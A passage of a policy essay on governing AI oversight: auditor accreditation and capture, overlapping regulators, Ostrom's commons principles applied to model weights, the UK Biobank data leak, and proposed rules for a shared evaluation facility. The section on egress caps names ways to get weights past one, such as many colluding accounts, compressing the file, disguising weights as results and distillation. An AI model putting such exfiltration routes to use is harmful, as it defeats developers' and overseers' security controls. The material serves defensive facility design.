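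The EU also lacks the middle layer. The European think tank interface has called on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to set up an accreditation scheme for outside assessors. It also wants public grants and competitions to help the market grow. The EU has a strong regulator but few recognised auditors, while Illinois has ordered audits without a settled way to recognise who is qualified to do them.

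### Audits that check the wrong thing

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) groups the American proposals by who would carry out the assessments. Some call for independent audits of particular uses, such as hiring. Others would license verifiers, create a single testing body, have a government agency approve models before release, or place evaluators inside companies. The clearinghouse combines private auditors with a single public body that oversees them.

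The Center warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors set their own criteria and compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice.

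The standards also depend on a young science. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center points out that it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. An accreditor can check fairly easily whether an auditor owns shares in its client, but it is much harder to check whether the auditor's test for deception works.

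Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The first is current best practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what the company says and uses more private information. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third and fourth levels. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so a certificate issued in 2026 does not prove that the company told its auditor everything.

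These limits strengthen the case for accreditors to include NGOs when they write standards. A disability organisation or a tenants' union may lack the staff to inspect a training run, but it knows which errors hurt its members. Without them, the standards are likely to focus on the risks that audit firms and developers already know how to measure.

### What overlapping authorities do well and badly

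Illinois, Washington and Brussels would form what political scientists call a polycentric system, in which several authorities are formally independent but take one another into account. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea in 1961 to describe American cities, where many local governments provide services side by side. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 empirical studies and analysed the findings of 112 in depth.

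The results were mixed, but many case studies of natural resources found that overlapping authorities helped people use a resource sustainably or adapt to change. Nearly a dozen found that they let people experiment and learn. Experimentation would be valuable for AI audits, since nobody knows which kind works best. Illinois could try yearly audits while the Commission tried direct evaluation, and each could copy what worked for the other.

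At least five studies found that learning between authorities is not automatic and depends on links between them. An Illinois auditor who had promised a developer secrecy might be unable to tell the Commission about a flaw in a test. Any secrecy agreement would need an exception for regulators, or the two systems would learn little from each other.

The review also lists ways in which polycentric systems can deteriorate:

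- coordination takes so much time and money that it outweighs the benefits
- people no longer know which authority is responsible
- powerful groups create rules or new forums that serve themselves
- groups without money or staff drop out, or others exclude them
- a few holdouts block a joint response
- the system becomes so complicated that people stop experimenting and leave it as it is

At least a dozen of the studies reported the first problem, that coordination takes more resources. For AI, the imbalance of resources between participants may matter more. A company with a large legal department can attend every consultation in Springfield, Washington and Brussels, while an NGO with three staff has to choose one. Several studies in poorer countries found that reforms meant to share authority had weakened local users' control over their own resources.

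The same formal layers can also work well in one place and badly in another. New York City and Flint, Michigan, both ran their water systems under the American division of federal, state and local authority. New York's became an international model of cooperation, while Flint's became widely known for neglect after a series of errors in the mid-2010s.

Most of the studies covered two years or less, so they provide little evidence of how often polycentric systems decay as they age. Water and climate were the most common subjects. The list is most useful as a set of faults to look for in AI oversight, because nobody has shown how likely each one is.

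### Pressure from companies and from the White House

An auditor or regulator is captured when it serves the interests of those it should be checking, or of whoever controls it. Both companies and governments could capture the bodies that audit AI.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic described in October. The pledge did not specify who would check the auditors, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that firms that do the work properly need protection from firms that undercut them. Both pieces come from people who sell audits and would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but their reasoning is plausible. A thorough audit costs more and is more likely to embarrass the client,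 so a developer that needs only a signature has reason to choose a less careful firm.

Many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that this puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. It recommends a pooled fund. Anthropic also favours a pooled fund and, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, has called for standards and licensing. Pooling works better when auditors are assigned neutrally, because a developer that pays into the fund but still picks its auditor can keep rewarding lenient ones.

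Established audit firms could capture the accreditor too, and press for entry requirements too expensive for universities and NGOs to meet. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, specialist endorsements, and teams that combine several organisations. An NGO with expertise in one language or one kind of harm could then qualify for that part of an audit without being organised like an accounting firm.

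Government pressure became a more concrete worry in November 2026. The Commerce Department has a centre for AI testing and standards, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on unnamed sources. An informal reporting line does not show that anybody changed a test result, but it does show how easily a formally independent centre can come under political direction. All three proposals in Congress would place their new regulator in the same department.

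The Federation of American Scientists had anticipated part of this problem. Its memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The memo therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under federal supervision. This would make it harder for a president's staff to alter a finding directly, but they could still pressure the clearinghouse, which would decide who may audit and which firm gets each job.

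Such pressure could make oversight harsher as well as more lenient. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Accreditors have good reason to examine a firm's funders, but a politically controlled accreditor could use such ties to disqualify evaluators whose conclusions were unwelcome.

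Secrecy would make either kind of capture hard to detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House's evaluation framework because the government would not disclose the framework's criteria, its trusted partners or the companies it covered. An accreditor could avoid this problem by publishing its criteria, its reasons for each refusal and its method for assigning audits, none of which would reveal a developer's secrets.

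### Several checks or a choice of the mildest

Having several authorities reduces the danger of capture if a company must satisfy all of them, but increases it if approval from any one is enough. Suppose three authorities have 30%, 50% and 70% chances of catching a particular breach. A company that can choose one will go to the first, and the breach will have a 30% chance of being caught. If all three examine the company independently, the chance that at least one catches the breach is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 89.5%.

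Competing private verifiers are closer to the first arrangement, unless the state sets a high minimum standard and checks that they meet it. Public rules on AI are closer to the second. A developer covered by both the Illinois Act and the EU's AI Act must comply with both. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. A company can delay a model's release in Europe to avoid the Commission, but it then loses sales there. If the White House influenced CAISSI's tests, the Commission could still run its own.

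The 89.5% figure depends on the authorities finding their evidence separately. If regulators in Illinois, Washington and Brussels all rely on one audit report, they will all miss whatever the auditor missed. A shared evaluation facility could supply some of this separate evidence. Its users would have no power to punish, but they could test the public version of a model that an auditor had already passed. For their results to count, the accreditor would have to be required to reply, with reasons, when an outside group submits evidence that contradicts an audit.

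## Model weights: which principles have no clear counterpart

A regulator can't recover a model's weights once somebody has copied them. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, and whoever has the copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the owner noticing. Ostrom derived her principles from studying resources that people take a little at a time, and how many of those principles still apply to weights depends on where the file is stored and who can access it.

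### Held, hosted and released

A weight file can be in one of three states:

- Held: the developer keeps the file on its own computers, and outsiders see at most the model's answers.
- Hosted: the file stays on one host's computers, and outside groups send experiments to it, including experiments on the model's internals.
- Released: anyone can download the file and keep it.

A developer that keeps a model's weights can give remote users access and later withdraw it, but it can't undo a release of the weights. Some developers choose a gated release, in which approved groups receive the weights under contract. Because each group gets its own copy, this works more like a release to fewer people than like hosting.

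The National Deep Inference Fabric hosts models that are already public, so nobody gains by stealing them. Hosting a closed model is harder, whether the facility or the developer hosts it for the facility's users. The "hosted" column below refers to closed models.

In the table, "clear" means a facility could apply the principle much as irrigators did. "Partial" means the principle applies only to something near the weights, such as computing time, or only to some of the people involved. "Missing" means nothing serves the same purpose.

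| Principle | Held by the developer | Hosted for remote use | Openly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Clear: one file, a known list of staff | Clear: one file, a register of users | Missing: nobody knows who has copies |
| 2. Fit with conditions, and benefits matched to contributions | Partial: the developer pays and benefits, but outsiders have no part | Partial: applies to computing time | Missing: use depletes nothing, and nobody can require contributions |
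| 3. Collective choice | Missing: the owner decides | Partial: users can set the queue, but the owner decides what happens to the model | Missing: no vote binds everyone with a copy |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | Partial: guards answer to the developer | Clear: the host logs every request, and auditors can report to users | Missing: copies can run unseen |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Partial: work for small lapses by staff | Partial: work for overuse | Missing: nobody can take a copy back |
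| 6. Conflict resolution | Missing for outsiders | Clear: a panel can settle disputes over access | Partial: courts can hear licence disputes, slowly |
| 7. Right to organise | Missing: outsiders' rules have no force over the file | Partial: the developer can withdraw the model | Clear, within the terms of the licence |
| 8. Nested layers | Partial: regulators above, no layer of users below | Clear: local groups, a host and a consortium | Partial: groups can federate, but no layer covers every copy |

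### The principles in turn

Boundaries are easy to draw while one party holds the model weights, because the resource is precisely defined and the host can list everyone with a login. After the weights are released, nobody can list everyone who has them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, point out that the developer can then no longer enforce safeguards, correct faults in the copies or prevent harmful uses. Garg, in *All the AI risks we cannot see*, proposes self-governing shared model repositories, based on Ostrom's principles, that could revoke the access of members who document their models badly. Those members would be unable to download new models, but they would keep every model they already had.

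Under the second principle, limits on use should suit the resource, and people who benefit should contribute. The lack of quotas for a released model is harmless, because one person's use leaves no less for others. The contribution requirement is harder to replace. A *zanjera* could tie a member's share of the land to days of work, but nobody can withhold a released model from people who did nothing to pay for it, or make them help fund its successor. A host can ask for contributions only because it controls the computing time.

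Collective choice is difficult because the users of a closed model don't own it. They could vote on the queue and the quotas, but they could keep an old version running for comparison with a new one only if the developer had agreed to this in a contract. Collective choice is easier for groups that train their own model. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, came from an open scientific collaboration that used a public supercomputer, and Garrido-Merchán rates it strong on collective choice. Members of such a project can agree on the licence before release and later vote to change the terms for the next version, but they can't recall copies already in use.

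Monitoring is easiest when the weights are hosted, because every request passes through one place. Valencia's farmers could see the next irrigation gate, but a host's users would normally see only their own requests, so they would depend on auditors to read the logs and report to them. When a developer holds its own weights, the monitors answer to the developer. Once weights are released, anyone can run a copy on a private machine where nobody else sees it.

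A host can answer small breaches with small penalties, such as a shorter booking after an overrun. But copying the weights does its full damage the first time, so penalties that increase with each repeat breach come too late to prevent it.

Hosting also suits the sixth and eighth principles. A small panel could settle a dispute over access within days, whereas a dispute over a public model's licence may go to court. Local groups, a host and a consortium can form layers of governance that cover every user of a hosted model, but with a released model these layers cover only the groups that choose to join.

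Release best fits the seventh principle, the right to organise. A group with its own copy can host the model and write its own rules without asking the developer, as long as the licence allows it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) warn in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that some licences are fragile, citing the restrictive and revocable licence of Meta's Llama models. Licence limits aside, a self-governing facility is easiest to found when nobody can control the weights.

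After release, the importance of the other gaps depends on what the model can do. A leaked research model with modest abilities may harm nobody. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues that found little evidence that open models add to the best-known kinds of misuse. Models have become far more capable since then, so the paper's finding is weak evidence about a frontier model leaked in late 2026.

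### The argument that every layer is subtractable

Garrido-Merchán would object to treating weights as a special case. His 2026 taxonomy divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. He argues that each is subtractable in some way that matters for governance, and that Ostrom's principles therefore suit all five. He concedes that released weights are "non-rival", meaning that one person's use takes nothing from another's, so his case for the model layer rests on other grounds.

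A developer that offers only a closed interface gives outsiders less than one that publishes the model's weights. Garrido-Merchán rightly treats this choice as an act of governance. But the choice affects how easily the owner can keep people out, not whether one person's use leaves less for others, since an owner can restrict access even to something that use doesn't deplete.

He also points out that information about how developers made their models is scarce. Developers score badly on openness about their training data, the labour behind it and their computing power. But this information is scarce because developers withhold it, not because reading it uses it up.

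His broad definition counts a resource as subtractable if either uncontrolled taking or too little upkeep degrades it. By that test, a lighthouse is subtractable, like a fishery, because it goes dark if nobody maintains it. Yet a lighthouse is a standard textbook example of a public good, since one ship's use of the light doesn't dim it for the next. The term then no longer distinguishes resources that can be overused from those that only need upkeep.

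Even the upkeep of weights concerns things around the file. Somebody has to store, run and document it, and keep the software working. Tan and colleagues call open weights "inert" without the computing power and other work that make them usable. They compare open AI models to a library whose books anyone may copy, but which has grown so large that readers need to hire a guide. In this comparison, only the guide's time can run out.

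Garrido-Merchán's argument therefore holds for hosting and upkeep but not for the weights. It is still useful to a testing facility, because hosting is much of what its members would share. He also says that a lasting AI commons has to cover several layers at once, since open weights don't shift power if one company still controls the computers. This claim doesn't depend on the weights being subtractable.

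A better argument would start from secrecy. Each person with access to a closed model's weights adds some risk of a leak, and a developer will accept only so much risk before it stops sharing. If one user copies the weights, they work as well as before, but the other users may lose their access. One user's act then leaves less for everyone else, which is subtractability in Ostrom's sense. The owner's willingness to share is the resource that runs out, and it can run out all at once, whereas overfishing usually depletes a stock over several seasons as each boat takes a little.

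### Why lost access can't deter copying

Suppose people keep a rule only when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Sanctions then stop working once the gain reaches that amount. In both of the invented examples below, the penalty is the loss of access to the facility, which is worth $5,000 to the user.

| | Overusing computing time | Copying the weights |
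|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of detection | One half | Certain |
| Penalty | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected penalty | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Does the penalty deter? | Yes | No |

A chance of detection above one in five is enough to deter overuse, so the host does not need to monitor it very closely. For copying, the gain is 2,000 times the penalty even if detection is certain. Losing twenty years of access worth $5,000 a year would still be a penalty of only $100,000.

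A larger penalty doesn't solve this easily. If detection were certain, a fine would have to exceed $10 million, and if the chance of detection were one half, it would have to exceed $20 million. A small NGO could never pay that, so the fine would deter it only up to the value of what it owned. If the facility required the money as a deposit, it would shut out the groups it was meant to serve. Criminal law can add prison, but only if investigators can find the thief and a court has jurisdiction.

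The calculation leaves out honesty. Most researchers would not steal a model whatever they stood to gain, much as Ostrom's irrigators usually kept the rules even though the fine for a first offense was tiny. But an irrigation community could survive a little water theft, whereas a single stolen copy of a model's weights may be impossible to recover.

A hosted model has no margin for even one leak of its weights. Suppose 500 people have access to it, and each has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without copying the weights or letting someone else copy them. If their conduct is independent, the chance of no leak is 0.999^500, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one leak in the first year, even though nearly everyone is trustworthy. Sanctions can handle most breaches at a facility, but the host has to make copying itself difficult.

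### A cap on outgoing data

Limiting how much data leaves the host can make copying difficult. If only one gigabyte can leave each day, copying a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) file takes 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

The cap makes graduated penalties partly possible again by dividing one final breach into many small ones. A user who sends out an unexplained gigabyte has taken a thousandth of the file, which is of little use alone. The host can ask for an explanation, give a warning or suspend the account while nearly all of the weights are still safe. This meets two of the conditions under which light penalties worked in the field: the first breach is small, and the damage is recoverable.

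This works only if the cap applies to all users combined, as the one proposed for the National Deep Inference Fabric's method would. If each account had its own allowance of one gigabyte a day, 100 accounts working together could copy out the file in ten days. A thief could also store each weight less precisely, and shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut the time from 1,000 days to 250. A cap also limits only the routes it covers, so an employee with direct access to the disks could bypass it.

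Somebody also has to read the logs, because a slow theft still succeeds if nobody notices it. Even then, the delay has some value. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so a model that took almost three years to steal would have lost most of its commercial lead, though it might still be dangerous.

Even with the cap, a user can imitate the model by training another model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words of English, so a limit that makes copying the weights very slow barely restricts the collection of text. The host could limit the number of questions instead, but evaluators often need many questions to get a reliable result.

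Some harmful information is smaller still. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can fit in a few lines, and word probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. A cap protects the weights file, but the host needs other rules to cover what people learn by using the model.

### UK Biobank: from downloads to remote analysis

Health-data enclaves are the nearest precedent for hosting something that many people need and anyone could copy. An enclave is a secure computing environment where researchers analyse medical records without removing them. UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers and has moved from downloads to an enclave. UK Biobank (2026) described its experience in an unusually frank report published in June, after people in China had offered some of the data for sale.

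From 2012, approved researchers could download UK Biobank records with names and other direct identifiers removed. They signed a contract to keep the records secure and delete them when the project ended. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received data this way. This gated release had the same boundary problem as released weights. In 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had still not confirmed deleting their copies.

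UK Biobank opened a remote platform to all its researchers in 2021 because the new genome sequences were too large to send out. In mid-2024 it made the platform the normal route for all data, with limited exceptions. Researchers could no longer download the files it supplied, but they could still download their own results, which journals require for publication. Nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records.

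In April 2025, the campaign group medConfidential (2025) reported seeing a letter in which users warned UK Biobank that a malicious user "could trivially export data" from the platform.

A year later, on 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods and services. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the records before exporting them, which would have let the files pass as research results. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

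An independent expert who reviewed the incident thought that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales without the tip-off, so the chance of detection was probably far below one half. The penalty of losing access was also poorly suited to the people involved. In two of the three cases, according to the institutions, someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account. Losing access would do little to deter a person who had none of their own, though the risk of losing a job might do more.

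Identifying the culprits was also difficult. Coded participant identifiers in a screenshot from one listing led UK Biobank to a project shared by two hospitals. One of the hospitals then obtained a dataset from the seller, but it came from a different project. UK Biobank banned both hospitals but may revisit the decision when the investigation ends. An organization hosting model weights could have even less evidence, because all its users would share one copy and a stolen file might contain nothing that identifies the account used to take it.

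### Bans, a long closure and a checked exit

UK Biobank banned the institutions it linked to the three listings. Punishing the institution makes some sense when the culprit borrowed a login, because it gives colleagues a reason to guard their accounts and watch one another, as Valencia's irrigators did. But it also hurts researchers there who did nothing wrong.

Closing the platform did much wider harm. At the British government's request, UK Biobank suspended access for everyone on 23 April and notified 28,582 researchers. The suspension stopped analyses already running, and some users reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines. UK Biobank expected to reopen in early May, but a later notice from its chief executive, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), announced a staged return planned from September and a six-month extension for every project. In late October a security firm had approved the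 platform but the government had not, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening.

Sharing can therefore end even when the resource is undamaged. The records were as useful in May as in March, but because of a few people's breach, thousands of others lost access for more than half a year. An AI developer would probably react at least as strongly if somebody copied a model from a shared host.

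UK Biobank has some smaller penalties for smaller breaches. It can suspend an institution that fails to file its annual report, and it rejects requests for exemptions from the download ban if the researcher is behind on such duties. Its rules on posting data by accident are less graduated. Researchers often publish their analysis code and sometimes include participants' records by mistake. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes automated searches that check newly published code within 24 hours. The policy allows penalties up to a permanent ban but doesn't specify any lesser ones. A warning seems a good first step when staff catch an accident within a day.

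UK Biobank's first remedy was to limit the size of outgoing files. In *A message to our participants* in April, Collins promised a strict limit and daily checks of everything that left the platform. The June report went further and ruled out reopening until a person or software inspected the outputs. Inspection was sensible for health data, since even one thousandth of the dataset contains the records of 500 people, and releasing them can do harm. A size limit should protect model weights better than it protects medical records, because one thousandth of a weight file is close to useless.

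Inspecting outgoing files would still help an organisation that hosts model weights, because it could catch things that a cap lets through. UK Biobank had followed the Five Safes, a British framework for research data that covers the data, projects, people, settings and outputs, but for outputs it reviewed researchers' publications, not the files they took away. The British government's new guidance on genomic data also focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). An evaluation facility that adopted the framework would need to check the files themselves before they leave.

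UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* describes planned controls on uploads from untrusted sources, in addition to those on downloads. The June report also warns about AI models that researchers train on participants' data. Someone who took such a model away might be able to prompt it to reproduce the records, so a file of weights can be a way to smuggle data out.

UK Biobank estimated that checking outputs by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, and it is buying an automated system it hopes to have in 2027. Eighty staff would be one for every 357 of its 28,582 researchers. If the work rises in proportion to the number of researchers, a facility with 500 users would need one or two checkers. That is probably too low for white-box research, because a checker can recognise a table of patients, but only a specialist could interpret the long list of numbers in a file of activations.

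## A worked set of rules for one shared facility

Suppose six NGOs and four university groups share 100,000 hours of graphics processor time a year, enough to keep about eleven processors running day and night. Their facility hosts open models and one small closed model that a developer has agreed to lend. It also holds secret test sets and buys black-box access to other closed models for all its members. Its rules draw on working institutions where possible, but nobody has tried them together, and the figures in them are assumptions.

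### How existing schemes share scarce time

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers computing time, data and model credits from public agencies and companies. It had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026 (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Applicants write up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess each request in a roughly monthly round, and a committee matches successful requests to resources. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of three months for a decision, plus one to three weeks to set up access. A team that only wants to try something out can request a start-up project of up to three months and get a decision within two weeks.

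NAIRR's users have little power over it. The NAIRR Pilot lists a steering committee made up of the federal agencies that contribute resources. A new operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, must convene a forum of users who elect their own chair and board. But under NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the forum's role is to share good practice and give feedback.

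CalCompute is a public computing cluster that California planned in its 2025 frontier AI law. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the text, a 14-member consortium is to design it: four members from universities and national laboratories, four technical experts, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups. No category has a majority, but one official, the Secretary of Government Operations, appoints the eight members in the first two.

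These seats stayed empty because the law required the legislature to provide money first. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. With the state agency's approval, a community group then formed its own consortium with researchers from seven California universities. The consortium's report is due by January 1. CalCompute therefore has no way to allocate time yet, and the law asks its designers to recommend one.

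Observatories have the most experience of letting users decide who gets access. Merrifield and Saari's *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009) suggested that applicants review one another's proposals, after Merrifield received 113 applications to assess for the European Southern Observatory. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, adopted the idea in 2021. Each team that applies names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals without knowing who wrote them. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal.

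*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared the results with those of the expert panels ALMA had used before. Across more than 20,000 proposals, the two systems produced broadly similar ranking patterns. In 2025, reviewers rated most of the written comments as high or adequate in quality, and 10% of the reviews as low. ALMA began hiding applicants' names at about the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

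The European Southern Observatory gives users a more indirect role. A users' committee with representatives from every member state nominates most of the people who allocate the observatory's telescope time, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020).

### Dividing the hours

| Pool | Hours a year | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40,000 | 4,000 for each member, released 1,000 at a time each quarter |
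| Peer review | 40,000 | The best-ranked proposals in two rounds: 24,000 hours for NGOs and 16,000 for universities |
| Reserve | 20,000 | 12,000 for urgent incidents and 8,000 for newcomers |

Equal shares let every group start work without having to persuade anyone. The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) similarly gives its researchers a default allocation on its cluster, and an advisory board reviews only requests above a set size, as NJIT's *Review and Evaluation* explains. The board considers whether the project needs the hours and can use them efficiently, but not its scientific merit. The shared facility's reviewers would have to consider merit too, because they have to choose between proposals that are all feasible.

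ALMA's method needs adapting for ten members. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that when the observatory tried the method in 2014, there were so few applicants that each had to review all the other proposals, and some had links with the people they were judging. In the facility, the universities rank the NGOs' proposals and the NGOs rank the universities', so nobody ranks a proposal that competes with their own for hours. Two outside specialists read everything and can refer a suspicious ranking to the appeals panel.

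No member can win more than 10,000 reviewed hours a year. NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but it draws on dozens of machines. A single large project could use up most of this facility's capacity.

For an urgent incident, such as a newly released model that helps users write malware, one university representative and one NGO representative can together release up to 3,000 hours within two days. Incident hours left over by autumn are allocated in the second round of peer review. A newcomer can apply for 1,000 hours to use over three months and gets an answer within two weeks, as with NAIRR's start-up projects.

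### Members, money and votes

An organisation can join if it:

- is public or non-profit, and tests AI systems as a regular part of its work
- names its funders and gets no more than 10% of its income from AI developers
- can protect material at the level of access it wants
- contributes 15 days of work a year, or pays for them
- publishes its results within a year of finishing a project.

For a university, the income test applies to the group that will use the facility. Organisations can qualify even if research is not their primary goal, unlike in the EU's scheme for internal platform data, which shuts out most campaigning NGOs for this reason. A small NGO can meet the security test by doing all its work on the facility's machines. An organisation can spend the 15 days reviewing proposals, writing test questions, translating them or checking scores, much as *zanjera* members contributed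 labour.

Existing members have a reason to keep newcomers out, because an eleventh member would cut each equal share from 4,000 hours to 3,636. The board therefore decides on admission under these published tests, and a new member's first-year hours come from the reserve.

| Board seats | Who sits in them | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | University users | The four university members |
| 3 | NGO users | The six NGO members |
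| 2 | Independent technical experts | A national science academy |
| 2 | People affected by AI systems, from outside the membership | Consumer and labour organisations |
| 1 | A representative of the funders | All the funders together |

Users hold six of the eleven seats, but neither universities nor NGOs have a majority. Board decisions need seven votes, so users cannot act without the support of at least one other member. No person or body chooses more than three members, which avoids the weakness in CalCompute's consortium. AI developers have no seat of their own. The board handles admission, contracts and the budget, while all ten users vote directly on quotas, the queue and which models to host. Those decisions need seven of the ten votes, so the six NGOs need the support of at least one university.

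Assume the facility costs $1 million a year. No funder may provide more than 25% of that, counting gifts of computing time or credits. Funding agreements last three years and end at different times. The facility also keeps $250,000 in reserve, which a start-up grant would have to supply. Because of the FrontierMath dispute, the facility must also tell question writers who is paying, and no funder may see secret questions that will be used to test its own models.

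California may offer another source of money. According to StateScoop, a state report of November 2026 recommended that CalCompute give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI, funded by a surcharge on the fees developers pay to verification organisations. A developer that disliked a study could not withhold the surcharge. But at a rate of 5%, verifiers would have to bill $20 million a year to cover this facility's budget, and the market for verification hardly exists yet.

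### Monitoring and penalties

Monitoring rises with the damage a user could do:

| Access | What the facility records | Check on outgoing files |
|---|---|---|
| Open models and public tests | Hours used, totalled each month | None |
| Secret test sets | Named staff, individual log-ins and recorded sessions | Software searches for test questions |
| The closed model | Named staff, recorded sessions and two people's approval for each new experiment | A specialist inspects every file; all users together can take out 1 gigabyte a day |

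The users appoint an auditor, whom they can replace, to read these records. They might be tempted to appoint a lenient one, so an accreditor like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes for audit firms could check the auditor's work.

The ordinary log shows a project number, the hours used and the size of outgoing files, so the auditor can see that a group has overrun its hours without knowing what it is investigating. Prompts, code and session recordings go into a sealed log. Opening the sealed log requires a written reason and two keys, one held by the auditor and the other by the appeals panel, and the group learns of it within 30 days. The facility deletes sealed material after 90 days unless an investigation needs it, but keeps the records of file sizes for two years because somebody might try to copy a model slowly.

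NAIRR protects its applicants less. It publishes project leaders' names and information about their allocations. Every resource provider, including Anthropic and OpenAI, has a representative on its matching committee. According to Dahan and colleagues, applicants can ask to be invisible to non-government partners only if all the resources they request are government-funded. A team that wants Anthropic's credits to test Claude may therefore have to show Anthropic its plan.

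Penalties follow a ladder:

| Step | Breach | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A first minor breach | A private notice; the member gives back any extra hours | Auditor |
| 2 | A second within a year | The same, plus a quarter off the next quarter's hours; other members are told | Auditor |
| 3 | A third, or carelessness whose damage nobody can undo | Up to three months' suspension from the kind of access misused | Board |
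| 4 | Deliberate or repeated serious harm | Expulsion after a hearing | Board |

A member can appeal to a panel made up of a lawyer, a technical expert and a user drawn by lot from groups with no stake in the case. The panel rules within ten working days. No penalty takes effect before the ruling unless the delay would put secret material at risk. Organisations that the board has refused to admit can appeal too.

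### Three breaches

A university group leaves a script running over a weekend and uses 1,150 hours that quarter instead of its 1,000. Other groups wait a day longer for their results. The auditor sends the group a private notice and deducts the extra 150 hours from its next quarter, which leaves 850. If the group overran by the same amount again that year, it would lose the extra 150 hours and another 250, leaving 600. It could have avoided both penalties by asking for more time in advance. ACCESS, which allocates publicly funded research computers in the United States, also lets projects request supplements.

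An NGO publishes its analysis code and accidentally includes 12 questions from a secret set of 400. The facility's software finds them within a day and the NGO takes them down, but somebody may already have copied them. The facility retires the 12 questions, along with any others built on the same templates. Because nobody can make the questions secret again, the case starts at step 3. The board suspends the NGO's access to secret test sets until the NGO has fixed its publishing procedure, for at most three months. The NGO keeps its ordinary hours and writes the replacements, which takes about 13 days at eight hours a question.

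A group might also publish a secret question on purpose, to show that the test is faulty. The rules let it describe the fault and report its results at any time, but not quote a question still in use. It can ask the appeals panel to retire the question, and once the panel does, anyone may publish it. A group that publishes a question before it is retired faces expulsion, because otherwise one member could ruin a test that all of them rely on.

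The third breach skips the ladder of sanctions, because losing access would not deter somebody who could sell a stolen model for millions. A researcher disguises pieces of the closed model's weights as experimental results. The specialist who inspects outgoing files misses the first two pieces and catches the third. The daily cap limits what could have left in those three days to at most 3 gigabytes of the 200-gigabyte model, or 1.5%.

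The facility closes the researcher's account immediately, stops all exports from the project, preserves the logs and tells the developer the same day. A panel hears the case within five working days. If it finds that the researcher tried to copy the weights, the board bars the researcher permanently and reports the case to the police. The board also expels the researcher's organisation if its staff shared log-ins or ignored warnings. Large files of activations can cause false alarms. If the alarm was false, the panel restores the lost hours and extends the project's deadline.

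The other nine members keep working throughout, except on the closed model, which stays offline while engineers check the host. UK Biobank's users had no such protection when their whole platform shut for months. The rules still can't prevent the developer from withdrawing its model.

### Three attempts at control

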